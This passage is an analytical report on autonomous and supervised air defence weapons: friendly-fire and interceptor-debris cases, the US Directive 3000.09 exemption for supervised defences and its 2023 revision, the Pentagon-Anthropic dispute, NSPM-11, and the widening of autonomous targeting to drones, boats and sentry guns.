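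An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), but it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Central Command did not say which weapon the other aircraft used, whether it had a crew or, if it did, what the crew thought the F-16 was. The case did not involve ground or naval air defence, and so far it offers no evidence about automatic fire.

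The Pentagon's chief spokesman announced the same day that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" for any engagement of US or allied forces by friendly units.

The new term, "incorrect targeting", fits *Gettysburg*, whose crew aimed at the wrong object, but it fits other accidents badly. When *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at chaff in 1991, rounds that carried on past the chaff hit *Missouri*, which the gun had not targeted. Nobody had targeted the F/A-18 pilot killed in 2003 either, if he died because an interceptor was searching for a missile that did not exist. Unlike "friendly fire", which describes only who hit whom, "incorrect targeting" names a cause, and in the F-16's case it did so while the full investigation was still under way.

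### Interceptors and debris on the ground

Even when the target is a real missile, shooting at it can kill people on the ground. An interceptor may miss or fail and fall with its warhead, or it may hit the missile and send wreckage down. The war in Ukraine has provided well-documented examples of both since 2022, though who was responsible is sometimes disputed.

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile landed at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the border, and killed two men. The next day Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, at first insisted it was not.

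A missile killed at least 15 people at a market in Kostiantynivka, in eastern Ukraine, on 6 September 2023. Ukraine blamed Russia. The New York Times examined missile fragments, satellite images and witness accounts, and concluded that the evidence pointed to a Ukrainian Buk missile that had gone astray. Ukraine's security service maintained that it was a Russian S-300. If it was a Buk, its target is unknown, so this is a less certain example than Przewodów of a stray interceptor that had been fired at a missile.

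On 1 June 2023, Ukraine said it had shot down all ten missiles that Russia fired at Kyiv. Falling debris killed three people outside a clinic, including a nine-year-old girl and her mother, who had been trying to get into its shelter.

Wreckage can land a long way from the interception because it keeps much of the missile's speed. Take a cruise missile flying level at 250 metres per second that breaks up 1,000 metres above the ground. Without air resistance, the pieces fall for

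√(2 × 1,000 ÷ 9.8) = about 14 seconds

and travel another 250 × 14 = 3,500 metres in that time. Air resistance shortens the distance, especially for light fragments, but an engine or an unexploded warhead can still come down well beyond the point of interception. A crew with several minutes can choose to fire while the missile is over fields. Against a ballistic missile descending on a city, there may be nowhere harmless for the pieces to fall.

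Holding fire would usually be worse. In Kyiv, ten interceptions caused three deaths, or 0.3 per missile, so shooting saved lives if each missile would otherwise have killed more than 0.3 people on average. That is a low threshold for a ballistic missile aimed at a city. The same calculation supports firing less strongly at Przewodów, where the men killed were in another country and the interceptor had protected nobody near them.

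It is not publicly known which mode the crews were using in any of the three cases. In Kyiv it probably made little difference, because an operator approving each shot would have seen a correctly labelled hostile missile on the screen and would have had every reason to fire.

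## The US exemption for supervised defences, 2012 to 2026

The US Department of Defense adopted a form of the machine-against-machine rule in November 2012, in Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before the military develops it, and again before troops receive it. Supervised defences such as Phalanx and Patriot are exempt from this review if they select objects and not people. The department reworded the exemption in January 2023, and in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the department to update the directive again.

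According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy does not prohibit developing or using weapons that attack people by themselves. News reports sometimes describe the policy as a ban on such weapons. The Army could have a robot gun that selected soldiers as targets once the officials had approved it. Canning wanted a human operator to take control whenever the target was a person, but under the directive, whether the target is a person or an object affects only how much approval the weapon needs.

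### The senior review

The latest published version of the directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the review before development. For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

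At the first review, the officials verify that the design will keep engagements within the time and area commanders intended, and that the weapon's way of choosing targets accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they look at results, such as tests against realistic enemy countermeasures and evidence that trained operators understand the controls. The tests must also have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does something unintended.

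At both stages, the officials check that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains this as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person does not have to approve each shot. An Aegis captain who approves doctrine statements before a deployment exercises that kind of judgement, even if the ship later fires in Auto-Special.

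The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) listed 11 points for the officials to verify over the two reviews, and the 2023 version lists 14. One of the three new points is the check on risks to non-targets, and the other two concern the department's ethical principles for AI. An exempt weapon therefore skips more checks than it did in 2012.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 text did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception, but the change may matter little because another clause still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews of every such weapon. The defence act for 2026 requires that Congress be notified of any waiver. Supervised air defences are exempt from the senior review, so their developers can skip it without a waiver or a notice to Congress.

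### The exemption, clause by clause

| Clause | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" | Rewording only |
| Targets | Any, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" | Mostly clarifies |
| Type of attack on crewed bases and platforms | Time-critical or saturation attacks | The same | No change |
| Defence of bases | "Static defense of manned installations" | Adds networked defence by a weapon located elsewhere | Clarifies, and may widen |
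| Defence of crewed ships and vehicles | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | Adds networked defence | Widens the text |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt, against any type of attack | Widens |

The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the new term for supervision does not allow a computer to do the supervising. In both versions the operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Neither sets a minimum time for this, so a system that gives the operator a few seconds to intervene seems to qualify.

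The change from "humans" to "materiel" matters little for missile defence, since both wordings rule out selecting a person. But under the 2012 wording, a lawyer could have argued that a weapon aimed at a truck full of soldiers was in effect selecting the soldiers. That argument is harder to make now, because a truck is clearly materiel even with soldiers inside.

Networked defence lets one unit protect another with shared radar data. In 2012 the exemption covered only "onboard" defence of a crewed platform, which, read literally, meant a ship protecting itself. Only the newer wording clearly covers *Gettysburg* guarding the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in 2024, or a Patriot battery defending a base some distance away. Aegis ships had escorted carriers for decades by then, so the department was probably updating the text to match existing practice.

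The exemption is for "local defense", but neither the original nor the revision defines the phrase. This mattered little while the weapon had to be aboard the ship or at the base. Once the radar, the launcher and the people being protected can be in different places, the exemption's scope depends on how far "local" extends, and the department has not set a distance.

The supervising operator also becomes harder to identify. Just Security expects that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms more than in any single weapon, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The problem arose in practice in 2003, when the order that led to the launch at White's F/A-18 came from a command centre away from the battery.

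### Defending machines against people

The clause on uncrewed vehicles widened the exemption most. Before 2023, a weapon that fired by itself to protect a drone boat needed the senior review. Now it is exempt if an operator can stop it and its target counts as materiel.

This clause is also looser than the one for crewed ships and bases. A weapon defending a crewed ship or base is exempt only when it is used for local defence to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks. For "operationally deployed" uncrewed vehicles and vessels, the exemption covers weapons used "for defending" them, with none of those conditions. The Department of Defense's flow chart has the same difference, so it is unlikely to be a drafting error.

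Suppose that a crewed enemy helicopter approaches an armed drone boat at 70 metres per second from 10 kilometres away. It will arrive in

10,000 m ÷ 70 m/s = about 143 seconds.

A remote operator has time to look through the boat's camera and decide whether to fire. On a crewed ship, a commander would have to explain why this was a time-critical attack before treating the weapon as exempt. That requirement does not apply to the drone boat, so it may fire by itself and kill the helicopter's crew to protect a vessel with nobody aboard.

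The case for the clause is that an uncrewed boat has no crew to notice an attacker, and its radio link may be slow or jammed. If the boat always needed approval to fire, an enemy could cut the link and then destroy it. But these reasons support a clause limited to attacks that leave no time for an operator to respond, the limit the department kept for crewed ships.

Supervision is also in doubt when the operator loses the link to the weapon. The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version omits that rule and instead exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no autonomous mode, so a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact does not qualify. A drone boat with a supervised defensive gun can still use the exemption for supervised defences, and the department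 does not explain whether the gun must stop firing when its operator can no longer reach it. The definition of supervision suggests that it should, since an operator with no link cannot intervene.

The rules for weapons with two modes are otherwise stricter than before. Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, but because it also has an automatic mode, it no longer qualifies for the exemption as a semi-autonomous weapon and has to qualify as a supervised defence.

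The department also narrowed what a semi-autonomous weapon may do by defining a "specific target group", the set of targets that an operator may approve together. A particular flight of enemy aircraft qualifies, but a whole class or model of aircraft does not. A weapon ordered to shoot down every ballistic missile in range therefore counts as autonomous. Just Security raises the question of what happens if a formation of tanks scatters after the operator has approved an attack on it. The same problem arises within seconds with aircraft, because a flight that splits up may mix with other traffic.

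Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision and co-wrote the automation bias studies, told reporters at the time that the revision was "not a major policy change" but a set of fairly minor clarifications, Inside Defense reported. His description is mostly right for missile defence, but it understates the effect of the clause on uncrewed vehicles, which exempts a use that previously needed six signatures, three before development and three before fielding.

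### What still applies to an exempt weapon

The exemption removes the two reviews but leaves most of the directive's other duties in place. The service that owns the weapon must test it against realistic opposition, keep monitoring it, and retest it after changes as the Pentagon's director of operational testing requires. The service must also certify that operators are trained, and it must write procedures they can follow. Commanders must obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, and they need senior approval to use an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption.

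If the directive had existed in 2003, Patriot would have been exempt as a supervised defence against time-critical attacks. The duties that still apply to exempt systems would have addressed much of what went wrong. They include training in what a system's autonomy can and cannot do, and displays that make clear which actions the system will perform.

The Army would have judged its own compliance, and it had already accepted known misclassifications. In a senior review, officials outside the Army would have made that judgment, and they had less reason to assume that operators would cope. The exemption does not remove every independent check, because the director of operational testing, who is also outside the services, evaluates exempt weapons under his oversight. But only the senior review includes an explicit check on risks to non-targets, which is the check most relevant to the problem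 of Patriot's broad missile criteria in the Tornado case.

The exemption also makes it easier to add targets to a weapon's list. A weapon that has passed the senior review must go through it again if engineers substantially change its intended targets. Developers of an exempt weapon can add aircraft, boats or drones without a senior review, as long as the targets are materiel and the use is still defensive. The same applies to new software. If the Army replaced Patriot's classification rules with an AI model trained on radar data, the system would have to meet the testing rules for AI, but it would not need the senior review.

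Since 2023, acquisition officials have had to make sure that each programme documents why its weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. These records help to distinguish containment from drift, but they are not public. However, programmes do not always follow the department's policies. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes a congressional watchdog's finding that weapons and other projects with AI do not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's AI guidelines.

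### A crewed aircraft under the two versions

Neither version protects the people inside an enemy aircraft. The 2012 text excluded "selecting humans as targets", but a system that selects a bomber is targeting the aircraft, even though its crew will probably die. The later version's term, "materiel", covers the aircraft more directly.

| What the weapon is meant to fire at by itself | 2012 | 2023 |
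|---|---|---|
| A missile about to hit a crewed ship | Exempt | Exempt |
| A crewed bomber attacking a base, from a battery at the base | Exempt, on the natural reading | Exempt |
| The same bomber, from a networked battery elsewhere | Unclear | Exempt |
| A crewed helicopter attacking a drone boat | Senior review | Exempt |
| A soldier attacking the base on foot | Senior review | Senior review |

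The exemption covers a bomber only if it is making a time-critical or saturation attack, but neither version of the directive defines "time-critical". A sea-skimming missile clearly qualifies. An unidentified aircraft four minutes from an airfield is a harder case, because if its approach counts as a time-critical attack, so does that of almost any aircraft flying towards a base.

The exemption depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, so accidentally shooting down a friendly jet or an airliner does not by itself take the weapon outside it. Shooting down the Tornado was what the directive calls an *unintended engagement*, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Testing, training and the rules of engagement have to protect the crew of a friendly jet.

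The department also limits how much protection it promises. In a definition added in 2023, it explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reducing risk as far as possible by never firing. That is reasonable for a crew under missile attack, but the department gives no figure for an acceptable level. Before the war in Iraq, a rate of two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties might have seemed acceptable.

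### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, was one of four companies that won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

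The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic had asked how the military was using Claude, which reports had linked to the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials worried that the company might try to restrict other operations. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued on 9 March. A district court in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for a stay, which the research service says undid the injunction.

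Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous ones. He objected to the unreliability of the software rather than to autonomous weapons in principle. That objection applies whatever the target is, whereas Canning's argument depended on the target.

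The Congressional Research Service's account of the dispute does not mention missile defence. Whether Anthropic's refusal would extend to it depends on the meaning of "fully autonomous". The service uses the phrase for weapons with a human "out of the loop", as opposed to weapons that an operator can watch and halt. By that definition, a supervised Patriot battery is not fully autonomous, and Anthropic's objection would not apply to it. But the directive counts a supervised system as an autonomous weapon, because it can select and attack targets without further input. Two people could therefore agree to keep Claude out of "autonomous weapons" but disagree about whether that includes Patriot.

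The dispute was more about permission than about any existing weapon. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon system.

### NSPM-11 and the missing update

Two months after the appeals court's ruling, Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and called for yearly reviews after that. No new version seems to have been published by early December. Hegseth may have issued one without announcing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. The law requires him to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

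The 2012 directive already required the department to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, although CSIS describes the yearly review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews could let the department respond to accidents sooner, but they could also widen the exemption in small steps, each easy to present as a clarification.

The memorandum mentions neither air defence nor the exemption. It calls for AI systems that are "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. The present exemption already requires something close to that. The memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". If Hegseth treated the senior review as such a barrier and weakened it, the exemption would matter less, because other autonomous weapons would be approved almost as easily as exempt systems such as Phalanx.

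The Anthropic dispute is the obvious background to the memorandum's passages on suppliers, although the memorandum does not name the company. Under these passages, no company may have the ability to disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or to prevent its use. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with temporary exceptions of up to a year. That would leave few limits on autonomous weapons other than the law and the department's own rules, while the department was rewriting the most important of those rules.

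In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies if it compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement. He asked, among other things, how the new version would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from firing on US forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He had received no reply about a week after sending the letter, when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

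A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, as its exemption for systems like Phalanx shows. The official may have meant that a person always decides to switch such a weapon on, but readers would naturally take this to mean that a person approves each shot.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. The Army's record with Patriot is a reason for more caution. Horowitz did see a role for Congress in requiring by law that people decide whether to use force.

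The wider policy in late 2026 favoured speed. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that on 5 November Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The department was also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

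### The Senate's provisions

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put much of the 2023 directive into law. The provisions drew mainly on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. Arms Control Today reports that the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

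The draft would require a system to let operators supervise and stop it, to have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would also require the Pentagon to set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would make the existing senior review a legal requirement.

The requirements that people can supervise a weapon and shut it off add little for supervised air defences, because a weapon must already meet both to qualify for the exemption. They would matter more for weapons that now operate without supervision. Writing the senior review into law would make no difference to supervised air defences either if Congress also copied the exemption.

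The record-keeping would give investigators the kind of data they lacked after White's death, and a repository of near misses would help in estimating Phalanx's accident rate, which nobody can now calculate. If crews reported near misses, engineers could find a fault like the one in Patriot's missile criteria before it killed anyone. The benefit depends on crews being willing to report their own mistakes, and outsiders would gain little if the repository were secret.

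The draft would also require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to ensure that these weapons perform as expected against a capable enemy. That office may not be able to do the work, because the Pentagon's budget request for the year cut its funding by two-thirds.

The bill apparently had not become law by November 2026, although POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has described the year's defence act as "almost done". The House has its own version, so the provisions would still have to be kept in the final text. Until then, the exemption and the review rest on a directive that the defence secretary can rewrite, as long as he tells Congress within 30 days.

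## From missiles to drones, boats and people: how the targets have changed

Under the Pentagon's directive, a supervised defence system may fire by itself at crewed boats and helicopters as well as missiles. Critics expect armed forces to gradually use more of that freedom until machines are choosing people as targets. *Slippery Slope*, a report on the arms industry by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes a trend towards autonomy that could end in weapons selecting individual targets without meaningful human control.

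The history of these weapons can test that prediction. If permission to attack machines spreads to people, that history should show that armed forces let their weapons fire without approval at one crewed target after another, and that the developers of the later weapons borrowed their hardware or rules from air defence.

### Boats and helicopters for Phalanx

The Block 1B upgrade of 1999 let Phalanx fire at small fast boats, helicopters, slow aircraft and floating mines, as well as missiles and fast aircraft. The new targets normally have people aboard, except for the mines and some of the aircraft.

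When the U.S. Navy upgraded Phalanx to engage new kinds of target, it also added a human operator. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) lists a "man-in-the-loop" and an infrared camera among the upgrade's features. According to a U.S. Navy fact sheet archived in 2004, Phalanx engages missiles and aircraft automatically, while the man-in-the-loop system deals with boats, helicopters and small aircraft. Watts and Bode report that early Block 1B guns needed someone to aim them at small boats using the camera. An upgrade programme for the Dutch Goalkeeper, which began in 2012, reportedly also let the operator track and engage fast boats manually.

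The navy gave up little by requiring this. Raytheon tested Phalanx against boats travelling at up to 80 knots, or about 41 metres per second. Such a boat needs

2,000 m ÷ 41 m/s = about 49 seconds

to cover the last two kilometres, while a missile flying just below the speed of sound needs under seven. An operator can look at a picture in that time. Ten boats attacking together would leave about five seconds for each, so a large enough group would bring back the pressure to fire automatically.

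The evidence that a person still approves these shots is getting old. Watts and Bode's remark concerns early versions, which leaves open whether later ones can aim at boats unaided. In its 2021 fact sheet, the U.S. Navy credits the camera with the ability to counter the added targets and no longer mentions an operator in that sentence, though this may be only a change of wording.

Raytheon's marketing came closer than the navy's descriptions to treating people as targets. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, a company presentation (Martin, 2007), lists a jet ski and a "Man-in-Water (Swimmer)" among the objects used in testing. One picture is captioned "Track Only Op", and the testers presumably only tracked the swimmer. Still, the list suggests that by 2007 the gun's sensors could follow one person in the sea. Martin also wanted a gun defending a site on land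 to be able to stop lightly armoured vehicles and slow civilian aircraft. He offered "Man-in-the-Loop, Autonomous or Integrated Operation" but did not say which mode applied to which target.

Air defence led to this extension, because the gun, the radar and the crew were the same. Besides the land-based gun, Naval Sea Systems Command, the navy's engineering organisation, describes two other offshoots, a missile launcher called SeaRAM and a mount for lasers. The hardware has spread widely, but mostly to other weapons for shooting at targets in the air.

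### Harpy and Harop

Israel's Harpy attacks radars, which often have their crews close by. It is a *loitering weapon*, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the launch crew of such a weapon sets the area in advance. On arrival, the weapon searches for radar emissions, chooses among them by programmed rules and attacks. Harpy selects and attacks its targets without human approval.

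Israel developed Harpy from its experience in the 1982 war in Lebanon, when it attacked air defences very successfully with anti-radiation missiles and decoy drones. Harpy is in effect a slow anti-radiation missile. A pilot who fires an ordinary anti-radiation missile often has a particular radar in mind, but a Harpy crew need not know of any radar when they launch. A later model, Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours. The radar it hits may have been somewhere else, or switched off, when a person last made a decision.

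Its successor Harop added a camera and a mode in which an operator supervises the attack and can call it off until a few seconds before impact. SIPRI found that users seemed to keep the fully autonomous mode for air defences and preferred human control against valuable targets such as armoured vehicles. The operator's role therefore grew as the targets expanded from radars to vehicles.

That did not protect the people in the vehicles. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh to hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. Its forces reportedly used the operator-controlled mode. If so, a person decided to hit the bus, as the machine-against-machine rule requires when the target is people.

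The United States, Britain and Germany all began developing loitering weapons that could attack by themselves, but cancelled them before they were finished. Cost and technical problems contributed, but SIPRI also names the controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason. The US Air Force reportedly did not want a weapon it could not control at all times. In 2017 SIPRI knew of only four loitering weapons in service that could complete an attack alone, all of them Israeli.

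Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile fits this restraint badly because it can choose a target with people inside, such as a tank. After launch into a chosen area, it can search for armoured vehicles by itself. It reportedly uses detailed radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings. According to SIPRI, it has no mode in which a person must approve the target it finds, although someone can guide it with a laser instead. A British minister told Parliament in 2014 that people acquire nearly all targets. That could still be true if British forces used the laser or found the vehicles themselves before firing.

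### Guns that look for people

Engineers in South Korea and Israel built guns designed to detect people. In 2017, SIPRI identified three models of these robotic sentry weapons: Samsung's SGR-A1 (completed in 2006), Israel's Sentry Tech (2007), and the Super aEgis II (2010) from the South Korean company DODAAM. They resemble ships' close-in guns but fire smaller rounds and are used mainly against people.

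The Super aEgis II can supposedly lock on to a human-sized target 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. All three weapons recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so none can tell a soldier from a farmer. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender. DODAAM was also said to be working on software that would tell friend from foe by uniform, rather than by a coded reply as IFF does.

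The SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech reportedly only raise the alarm. An operator then speaks to the person detected through the weapon's audio equipment and decides whether to shoot. Each SGR-A1 needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Outsiders have long disagreed about whether the SGR-A1 could also fire without an operator, and SIPRI's account of this rests on press reports.

DODAAM first designed the Super aEgis II to carry out every step by itself, including a spoken warning. Prospective buyers worried that the gun would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company introduced three modes. In the most restrictive, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. In the second, the gun acts by itself while a person watches and can override it, and in the third it acts without supervision.

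DODAAM has said that every user chose the mode that requires a password. The company has an interest in reassuring people, and SIPRI took the statement from a 2015 BBC article. Even if the statement was accurate, the other two modes remained in the product, and a future user could select them, as the US Army later did with Patriot's automatic mode.

The arithmetic behind automatic fire at missiles hardly applies to a sentry gun. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second needs

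3,000 m ÷ 1.5 m/s = 2,000 seconds,

or about 33 minutes, to reach a gun that has detected him at 3 kilometres. A vehicle or a gunman with a rifle shortens this a good deal, but the operator will usually have time to look, speak and wait for an answer. Sentry guns are attractive for a different reason, which is that a camera doesn't get tired. Watching through the night requires automatic detection, and a person can still decide whether to fire.

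Both countries began these programmes to guard borders. South Korea's was meant for the Demilitarized Zone, the strip between it and North Korea, but the 1953 armistice forbids such weapons there. SIPRI writes that neither South Korean gun was ever fielded in the zone, despite headlines to the contrary. South Korea instead tried the SGR-A1 in Iraq and Afghanistan and has since retired it. Israel placed Sentry Tech along the Gaza border. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates reportedly bought the Super aEgis II to protect air bases and other sites. SIPRI's history gives no evidence that the designers started from a naval gun or that armies carried over their rules for using one.

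### Drones as targets

Drones fit the machine-against-machine rule better than any of these targets, because nobody is aboard. They have also become the most pressing problem for air defence. Ukraine has faced hundreds of long-range attack drones on its worst nights, far too many to shoot down with Patriot missiles. Since 2025 it has increasingly used interceptor drones, small aircraft that ram the attacker or explode next to it. A pilot usually flies the interceptor by video link. In some models, software steers the last stretch towards a target the pilot has already chosen.

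Ukrainian developers have also built gun turrets, such as Sky Sentinel, that use a computer to find, track and aim at drones. The available descriptions are mostly promotional, so they are poor evidence of how often crews let a turret fire without approval. Russia's export agency advertises a mode in which the Pantsir-S1, a vehicle with guns and missiles, finds and engages targets automatically. Watts and Bode quote a Russian spokesperson as saying that, after experience in Syria, a newer version could hit any type of drone. Here a force began using a weapon that could already fire by itself against uncrewed targets, which is the kind of extension the rule allows.

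Adding drones as targets can still endanger people, because speed no longer separates the targets from aircraft with people on board. Phalanx rejects objects below a minimum speed. Suppose that the limit is 100 metres per second. The gun would accept a missile flying at 300 as a target but reject a helicopter at 70 and a light aircraft at 60. Many long-range attack drones fly at about 50. To catch them, engineers have to lower the limit below 50, but the gun then also accepts the helicopter and the light aircraft, so the system needs another way to tell them from drones. A sales manager at Thales, the French maker of the Crotale missile system, explained the need for the company's new thermal camera by saying that with radar alone, "you don't know what it is".

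Slow targets also weaken the case for automatic fire, at least when they come one at a time. A drone at 50 metres per second takes 200 seconds to fly 10 kilometres, long enough for an operator to check the camera. If twenty arrive together, the operator has 10 seconds for each. A setting that works for one drone may therefore fail against twenty, and the crew may not know how many are coming.

### The Pentagon's counter-drone memo

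In the United States, the recent changes concern who may use counter-drone weapons and how fast officials approve them. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), describes guidance signed on 8 December 2025. The guidance replaced about ten older memoranda and gave commanders on the ground discretion to act against "all manner" of drone threats.

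Defense Secretary Hegseth followed this with a memo dated 28 September 2026. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo aimed to reduce delays in approving software and radio frequencies and in reviewing weapons safety. The military was to cut software approval times for tested systems from months to days or weeks. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, was to collect technical data and shared hazard assessments for the safety reviews.

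The corrected copy of 5 November, the version that calls delay a "risk of inaction", changed little of this. Vincent describes the differences as legal housekeeping. Hegseth removed references to a deputy general counsel, including a line about that lawyer's help with fielding reviews, and routed completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser. Vincent reports no new type of target and no change to human approval of a shot. The memo does not give permission for autonomous fire.

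It could still affect bystanders, because it makes refusing a request riskier for an official than approving it. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a reposted Pentagon summary of the September version, an official who denies a request must send the task force written reasons. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. The summary describes no similar paperwork for an approval that later proves unwise. Some of the American bases and infrastructure these weapons are meant to protect are near towns and under civilian air traffic, so a cautious reviewer might have good reasons to refuse.

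According to the same summary, the services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This is sensible for cosmetic changes such as new paint. A software update that lets a gun accept slower targets matters more because it could endanger helicopters, though the gun's engineers might regard it as routine. The reference to the same configuration and use suggests that such an update should prompt a new review, if someone recognises it as a new use.

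### V2U and Kargu-2

Reports of weapons that select ground targets by themselves are harder to assess. The strongest recent claim is about the V2U, a Russian loitering weapon that appeared in February 2025. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can "reportedly" use AI to find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming has cut off radio control.

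Ukrainian intelligence has the best access to V2Us that have come down on Ukrainian territory, but it serves one side in the war and benefits from portraying Russian weapons as reckless. The claim is credible about the drone's capabilities but weaker about how Russia lets it operate. A camera, a computer and target-recognition software in a wreck show that the drone could choose its own targets. To establish that it did, investigators would need its mission data, or an attack on something that no operator could have selected before launch.

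The evidence on the Turkish Kargu-2 is similarly incomplete. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Libyan government forces had used the drone to hunt convoys and retreating fighters without needing a data link to the operator. Some analysts took this to mean the drone had chosen its own targets. STM, its manufacturer, disputes that and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. PAX is also concerned that Kargu can use facial recognition against people, which would make a person the target even in the narrowest sense.

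A drone that strikes after losing its link to the operator may still be hitting a target that a person chose. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could keep flying and strike after losing the signal. To a witness on the ground, a drone that had chosen its own target would have looked much the same.

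When these weapons select targets, they do so for a different reason than air defences do. A ship fires automatically because an incoming missile leaves too little time for a person to decide, whereas an attack drone may do so because jamming has cut off its operator. Russia could therefore have developed the V2U drone even if the Phalanx naval gun had never existed.

### A slope or a limit that held

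| Weapon | People at the target | Firing without approval | Connection with air defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against boats and helicopters | Usually aboard | No in early versions, unclear since | Same gun and crew |
| Harpy | Often near the radar | Yes | Built to attack air defences |
| Harop against vehicles | Usually aboard | Reportedly no | Successor to Harpy |
| Dual-Mode Brimstone | Tank crews | Yes, within a set area | None apparent |
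| Sentry guns | The target is a person | Reportedly not used | Similar design, separate purpose |
| Counter-drone weapons | Nobody aboard | Possible in some systems | Direct extension |
| V2U and Kargu-2 | Likely | Alleged | None apparent |

Those who see a gradual extension can point to real changes. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* says the older weapons that fired on sensor data were mostly defensive, were often fixed in place beside their operator, and had a limited set of targets. It then records more producers in more countries, new environments and wider capabilities, each of which removes something that once kept the weapons away from people.

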